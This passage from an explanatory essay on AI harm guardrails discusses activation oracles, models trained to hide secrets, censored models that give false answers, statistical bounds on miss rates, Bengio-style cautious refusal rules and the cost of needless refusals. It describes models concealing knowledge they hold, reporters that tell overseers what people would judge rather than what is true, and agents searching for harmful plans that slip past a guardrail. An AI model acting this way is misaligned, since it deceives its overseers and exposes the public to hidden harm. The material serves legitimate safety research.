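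They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had built one such model to play the game Taboo. It gives hints about a secret word without saying it, and the word appears in neither its prompt nor its training data. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added models that hold information about the user's gender but deny having it, and models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it.

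The oracle named the Taboo word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles made these gains without training on activity from models with secrets. But an oracle that misses the secret word about four times in five would be a poor basis for approving a chemical. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle is often wrong and answers even when its confidence is low.

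An oracle may also report judged harm, because it can use the internal activity to reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. At the plant, it would recover the sensor logs, find nothing unusual in them and report that the water is safe. It would be a human simulator even though it reads the predictor's internal activity. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that reconstructs the text can score as well as one that reads the model's knowledge. It proposes better training conversations and input from several layers at once, but expects these to solve only part of the problem.

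Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food, and then showing them only a name, so the oracle couldn't get the food from the text. For the openly available models, the oracle answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for a model with no oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35 percent correctly.

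The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts. The models answered more than 80 percent of direct, open-ended questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. A guardrail's question about harm is usually yes-or-no, so the managers should also try open-ended ones, such as "What will be in the tap water after a month?"

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model so that the persona can draw directly on the model's internal states. An honest persona could reveal something the model was withholding. But it might instead say what an imagined honest person would sincerely think, which is again a judgement.

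Given how often oracles guess wrong, an oracle's warning about the water would justify testing the taps, but its silence would not justify skipping the test.

### Models that already hide what they know

Researchers built the Taboo models to keep secrets, and an artificial secret may be unusually easy or hard to find. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead used models from Chinese developers that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

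The researchers wrote 90 questions with more than 1,500 facts as reference answers. They put each question to the smaller of their two main models ten times, and its answers together contained 26 percent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, the model gave 73 percent of the facts. That training couldn't have taught it these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

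They also tested ways to detect the false answers. The simplest was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. But when they asked the smaller model to report its own errors, it reported them more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Managers who ask a guardrail only whether its last report was honest could therefore get a misleading reply, so they should also present the report as another model's. Probes took less compute and did about as well as the model's own classification on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one. No method removed every false answer.

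This is good evidence that models can contain information they leave out of their answers, and that simple questions can elicit some of it. It is weaker evidence about concealed harm, because the reference facts came from another language model and were all things people had already written. A model that reproduced what well-informed people say about Tiananmen Square would get a perfect score. One of the most effective prompts called for the reply of an "Unbiased AI", and the responses then often attributed the false claims to a censored AI, so the model was distinguishing between two speakers, and the better-informed one happened to be right.

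The censored models also learned to suppress particular answers. Casademunt and colleagues found that some of the best methods seemed to work by disrupting this suppression, since even ordinary chat examples helped. A human simulator at the water plant has instead learned to predict whether people would judge that harm occurred, and disrupting that behavior might not make it predict whether harm actually occurred.

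### How many concealed cases are enough

Suppose the managers build 300 independent cases of concealed harm and the guardrail blocks them all. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, they set that probability to 5 percent:

$$(1-m)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

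If a guardrail misses none of 300 test cases, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses less than about 1 percent of such cases. When a test has no misses, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take nearly 3,000 cases with no misses. If the guardrail misses one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

The cases have to be independent, and concealed cases often aren't. The managers might think of ten ways to hide a poisoning and write 30 versions of each. If the guardrail catches either all 30 versions of a given method or none of them, they have in effect run only ten tests. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. Benchmarks can have the same problem. Roger and colleagues generated thousands of possible actions for their diamond programs from only 105 templates, so the number of programs overstates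 how many kinds of tampering they tested.

Reusing the test cases also weakens the result. A guardrail that misses exactly 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. If the managers try 20 such guardrails on the same cases and keep any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent, assuming their errors are unrelated. They should choose the guardrail with one set of cases and measure its miss rate on a second, unused set.

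Even a perfect procedure measures only the kinds of harm that the managers could construct. Suppose these make up 80 percent of the concealed harm the plant will face, and the guardrail misses 1 percent of them but all of the remaining 20 percent. Its overall miss rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.208$$

or about 21 percent, and no number of extra cases of the familiar kinds would reveal it. The 80 percent isn't fixed either. If an agent searches for plans that pass, the miss rate among its harmful plans could approach 100 percent while the test score stays the same.

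## Setting the refusal rule when the report may be the wrong one

Testing may leave the managers unsure whether "harm" in the predictor's report means actual harm or judged harm. They can treat the two meanings as rival theories and choose a refusal rule that works while both remain possible. For the new chemical, the actual-harm theory gives a probability of 0.30 and the judged-harm theory gives 0.022. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, the average is 0.0498, so a guardrail with C at 0.05 allows the chemical. The guardrail would block it if the weight on actual harm were 0.101 instead of 0.1, and a predictor is unlikely to get that weight right to within 0.001.

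A guardrail that refuses whenever any plausible theory reaches C would use 0.30 and block the chemical. Bengio explains the reasoning in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The correct theory must be among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts harm, the action is safe.

A false theory that the predictor finds plausible can only make the guardrail too cautious, but a theory missing from the list can let harm through. Sampling theories from the predictor won't reveal the gap, because the predictor hardly ever generates the missing theory. Bengio would therefore make sure that the predictor considers every theory people have written down. That should help here, since people do discuss harm that goes unnoticed. But he also assumes that the data are not consistently wrong, and missed poisonings are all errors in the same direction.

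### Two bounds on the true probability of harm

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into theorems. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. In a majority vote, the others could outvote that member. If the committee always adopts its highest estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the paper gives two ways to account for how plausible each one is.

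One result is for independent data, where every observation comes separately from the same unchanging distribution. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it gives, and picks the theory with the largest product:

$$\tilde{T} = \arg\max_T \; P(T \mid D)\,P(H \mid a, T)$$

With enough independent data, the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability gives harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does. The true theory then has more weight than any rival, so a rival can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm.

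This result assumes that the true theory is on the list with some prior weight, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. It doesn't give the amount of data needed. If the true theory is missing, the weights may never settle. In the paper's example, a coin is fair, but the only theories on the list are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. Each theory's weight then keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

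Data from the plant are not independent, because the outcome of one change affects which change the managers try next. The result for dependent data allows for this. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction κ (α in the paper) of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If the actual-harm theory has weight 0.1 and the other theory has weight 0.9, the guardrail keeps the actual-harm theory when κ is 0.1 or less.

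The managers also choose δ, the chance of failure they will accept. If

$$\kappa < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where the last term is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. This works because the true theory rarely loses most of its weight. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's weight. The price does not rise on average. If it had more than a 5 percent chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and waiting to sell at that price, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average.

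If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, κ must be below 0.005. That is easy to arrange with two theories, but under a prior that halves a theory's weight for every bit, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and κ must be even smaller. The managers don't know the true theory's prior weight, so they can't check whether κ is small enough. The paper also has a version without a cut, which divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. For the new chemical this gives 0.03/0.005 = 6, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

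*CIVeX* (2026) applies a similar worst-case rule to AI agents that operate software. Its verifier allows an action only if the action passes under every candidate causal graph. The guarantee, which requires the true graph to be among the candidates, limits the share of all proposed actions that the verifier wrongly allows. If that limit is 5 percent and the verifier allows only 10 percent of proposals, half of the allowed actions could be harmful.

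### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary randomly around that average. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as profitable actions can be for a company.

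Each episode lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of these guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harm probability it compares with C |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Average over all 1,024 theories |
| Largest product | That of the theory with the largest weight times harm probability |
| Plausible set | Highest among the theories that survive the cut κ |
| Cheating | The true one, which a real guardrail would not know |

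With κ close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. Taking more risk raised the reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1, early deaths eventually lowered it. With κ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and deaths. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low κ, even though the data were not independent and some theories were not distinct.

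Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when C was 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns has a 93 percent chance of dying. Similarly, if the managers approve 25 changes, each with an independent risk of just under 5 percent, the chance of at least one harm is about 72 percent.

When κ was large, the plausible-set guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But it usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. Most of the overestimates were for safer actions, where they matter less.

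The bandit doesn't test concealed harm, because the agent sees every reward and an explosion depends only on the reward. Two theories that predict the same rewards therefore predict the same explosions. At the plant, two theories can predict the same records but different numbers of people poisoned by the water.

### What more data cannot settle

Bayes' rule shows what happens to two such theories:

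$$\frac{P(\text{actual} \mid D)}{P(\text{judged} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{actual})}{P(\text{judged})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{actual})}{P(D \mid \text{judged})}$$

If the records are equally probable under both theories, the last fraction is 1, so odds of one to nine stay at one to nine however many records we collect.

The result for independent data does not apply here, because it needs theories that differ in what they predict people will observe, and the actual-harm and judged-harm theories predict the same observations. Suppose the actual-harm theory is true but has a weight of only 0.05. Multiplying each theory's weight by its harm probability gives 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 for the actual-harm theory and 0.95 × 0.022 = 0.021 for the judged-harm theory. The guardrail uses the harm probability from the theory with the larger product, which is 0.022, and allows the chemical. More data of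 the same kind will never correct this error. The actual-harm theory has the larger product only if its weight is above about 0.068.

Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote that the result for dependent data doesn't need distinct theories. Under this result, the guardrail protects the town by keeping both theories instead of waiting for data that distinguish them. With a prior weight of 0.05 and δ at 0.05, κ must be below 0.0025, so the actual-harm theory easily survives and the guardrail blocks the chemical. But if the managers raise κ to 0.1 to avoid needless refusals, the guardrail discards the actual-harm theory and uses 0.022.

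Errors in the harm data can also remove the correct theory. The theorem's guarantee covers whichever theory generates the data. If poisonings are recorded as "no harm", that theory is the judged-harm one, and the guarantee applies to P(J). In the earlier example, one unrecorded harm moved the odds nine to one towards judged harm. Starting from equal weights, the actual-harm theory's weight falls to 0.1 after one such record, 0.012 after two and 0.0014 after three. A κ of 0.005 would therefore keep the theory after two missed poisonings but remove it after a third. Contextualised data would avoid this if they recorded each verdict only as something a person said.

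Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it lead to the same distribution of data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that once the identifiable part of a model is known, the data add nothing to prior knowledge about the rest. People can still learn something about the rest if their prior links the two parts. For example, if the prior links corrosion to illness, tests on old pipes might raise the actual-harm theory's estimate of the chemical's danger from 0.10 to 0.30. The tests would not change the odds between the two meanings of "harm".

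One response is to use many sets of weights instead of one. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), a work on decision theory, describes combining one prior for whatever the data can identify with every possible distribution over what they can't. For the new chemical, this gives every average from 0.022 to 0.30. A guardrail that uses the top of the range blocks the chemical, and no one has to justify a weight of 0.1.

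All these rules need someone to supply the 0.30. If the reporter is a human simulator and returns 0.022 however the managers ask, there is no higher number for a cautious rule to use. Matt MacDermott, who wrote the 2024 paper with Bengio and colleagues, agreed in a note to readers that getting the harm estimates probably requires advances such as solving ELK.

### Comparing an action with abstaining

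The log-odds guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 would judge the chemical by how much it raises the risk compared with abstaining, counting any decrease as zero. Suppose keeping the present chemical carries a risk of 0.01. Under the actual-harm theory, switching raises the log-odds by

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.75$$

A threshold of 1 lets the odds of harm rise by a factor of up to about 2.7. The guardrail blocks the switch because the increase exceeds that limit. Under the judged-harm theory, the probability rises from 0.0104 to 0.022, which raises the log-odds by only 0.76, so the guardrail allows the switch.

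With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the averaged probabilities are 0.0104 for abstaining and 0.0498 for switching. The increase is 1.61, so this guardrail blocks the chemical that narrowly passed a fixed threshold of 0.05. It would do so as long as the actual-harm theory had a weight of at least slightly more than 2 percent. This fits the paper's prediction that a dangerous reading will push the guardrail towards withholding, provided the predictor hasn't ruled that reading out.

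The rule is so sensitive here because the background risk is low. For the same reason, it would block a change that raised the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. The designers can prevent this by treating all very small probabilities as equal, which the paper already does to avoid infinite log-odds. When the background risk is high, the rule can be too lenient: it would allow a change that raised the probability of harm from 0.50 to 0.70, because the log-odds would increase by only 0.85.

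Small increases can also accumulate. If ten approved changes each add 0.5 to the log-odds, a risk of 0.01 grows to about 0.60, even though each change is below the threshold of 1. The paper therefore defines a separate limit for the total increase over a deployment.

The comparison assumes that abstaining is safe. If the plant ran out of its present chemical and untreated water carried a risk of 0.40, switching, at a risk of 0.30, would lower the log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it. Switching may be better than leaving the water untreated, but bottled water might be much safer than either. Bengio and colleagues state that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that an AI agent needs a conservative action to fall back on.

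If the predictor reports judged harm, the comparison also favours the option whose harm is harder to detect. Everyone would notice illness from untreated water, but the review team would miss most of the metal poisonings. The new chemical would look safer even if it harmed more people than the untreated water.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when the value it expects falls below a fixed level. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a very large loss as possible, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.

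This helps against concealed harm. An operator who keeps using the present chemical could be the mentor without knowing anything about metal in old pipes. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the possible loss is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause an event that a short program could recognise from the history of actions and observations. "A new chemical enters the water" is such an event, even if nobody later notices the illness. The expected number of times the agent defers for safety is also limited.

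However, the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't make some harmless improvements. The protection also ends for an event once a mentor has caused it, for instance by trying the new chemical. And the agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

### The price of needless refusals

The 2024 paper lists overcautiousness as an open problem. A simple theory can fit any amount of past data and still predict harm from a harmless action. For example, "every change made after next January will poison the town" fits all the existing records. If this theory takes 20 more bits to describe than a sensible one, its weight is about a million times smaller, and a κ of 0.005 removes it. But if κ is low enough to guarantee that a complicated true theory survives, the January theory may survive too. The guardrail would then refuse every change from January onwards.

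To compare more practical rules, suppose the plant receives 1,000 proposals. The predictor again averages the two meanings of harm with weights of 0.1 and 0.9:

| Proposals | Number | P(H) | P(J) | Averaged report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Harmless but alarming | 100 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| Small hidden risk | 60 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Openly dangerous | 20 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
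| Dangerous but concealed | 20 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.0498 |

A refusal is needless if P(H) is below 0.05. Every rule below blocks the openly dangerous proposals, so the table counts only the other effects:

| Rule | Concealed dangers blocked | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Average, C = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, C = 0.04 | 20 | 100 |
| Highest plausible reading, C = 0.05 | 20 | 100 |
| Average, C = 0.05, and refuse if the report for H is at least twice the report for J | 20 | 0 |
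| Average, C = 0.05, with the review team deciding cases from 0.04 to 0.05 | 0 | 100 |

The concealed proposals would cause about six poisonings if they all went ahead. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 therefore leads to about 17 needless refusals for each poisoning it prevents, which is worthwhile if most of the refused changes are minor upgrades. The cautious rule leads to as many needless refusals here because the judged-harm theory overestimates the risk of the alarming proposals. The managers could avoid those refusals by using only the actual-harm theory's estimates, but they would have to know which theory was which.

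A lower threshold stops working if the predictor reports only judged harm and an agent learns to hide harm completely. P(J) for the proposals with hidden harm then falls to 0.01, the same as for routine ones. The managers would have to refuse all 1,000 proposals to block the harmful ones, 960 of them needlessly.

Refusing when the two reports differ looks best in the table because this predictor still gives some weight to actual harm. A pure human simulator gives the same report for H and J, so the rule would block none of the concealed proposals. With a direct translator, the ordinary threshold already blocks the concealed proposals, and the extra rule needlessly refuses the 60 proposals with a small hidden risk, since 0.04 is more than twice 0.012. The managers should also count only gaps where the report for H is higher. For a routine change, a direct translator reports 0.001 for H and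 0.010 for J, so a rule that counted twofold gaps in either direction would block every harmless proposal.

The review team does worst. Of the 120 borderline cases it receives, 100 are harmless but look alarming and 20 are dangerous but look normal. If the team judges them by the forecast sensor logs, it refuses the harmless ones and approves the dangerous ones. Human review helps only if it brings in new evidence, for example by running the chemical through a section of old pipe and testing the water. That would require 120 tests and delay the 100 harmless proposals somewhat, but the team could then approve them.

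The managers might also want to adjust the guardrail as they gain experience. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a method that updates the level of caution after every decision:

$$\text{new caution} = \text{old caution} + \eta \times (\text{observed loss} - \text{target})$$

Here η sets the size of each step. Caution rises after a harmful outcome and falls slightly after a safe one. Provided that enough caution always leads to a safe default, the long-run rate of observed losses converges to the target or below, even if an adversary chooses the cases. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets.

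A poisoning that nobody notices counts as a loss of zero, so it loosens the guardrail. If the review team detects 5 percent of harms and raises no false alarms, an observed harm rate of 1 percent means an actual rate of 20 percent. After a year with no observed harm, the managers can safely relax the guardrail only for harms they would have detected.
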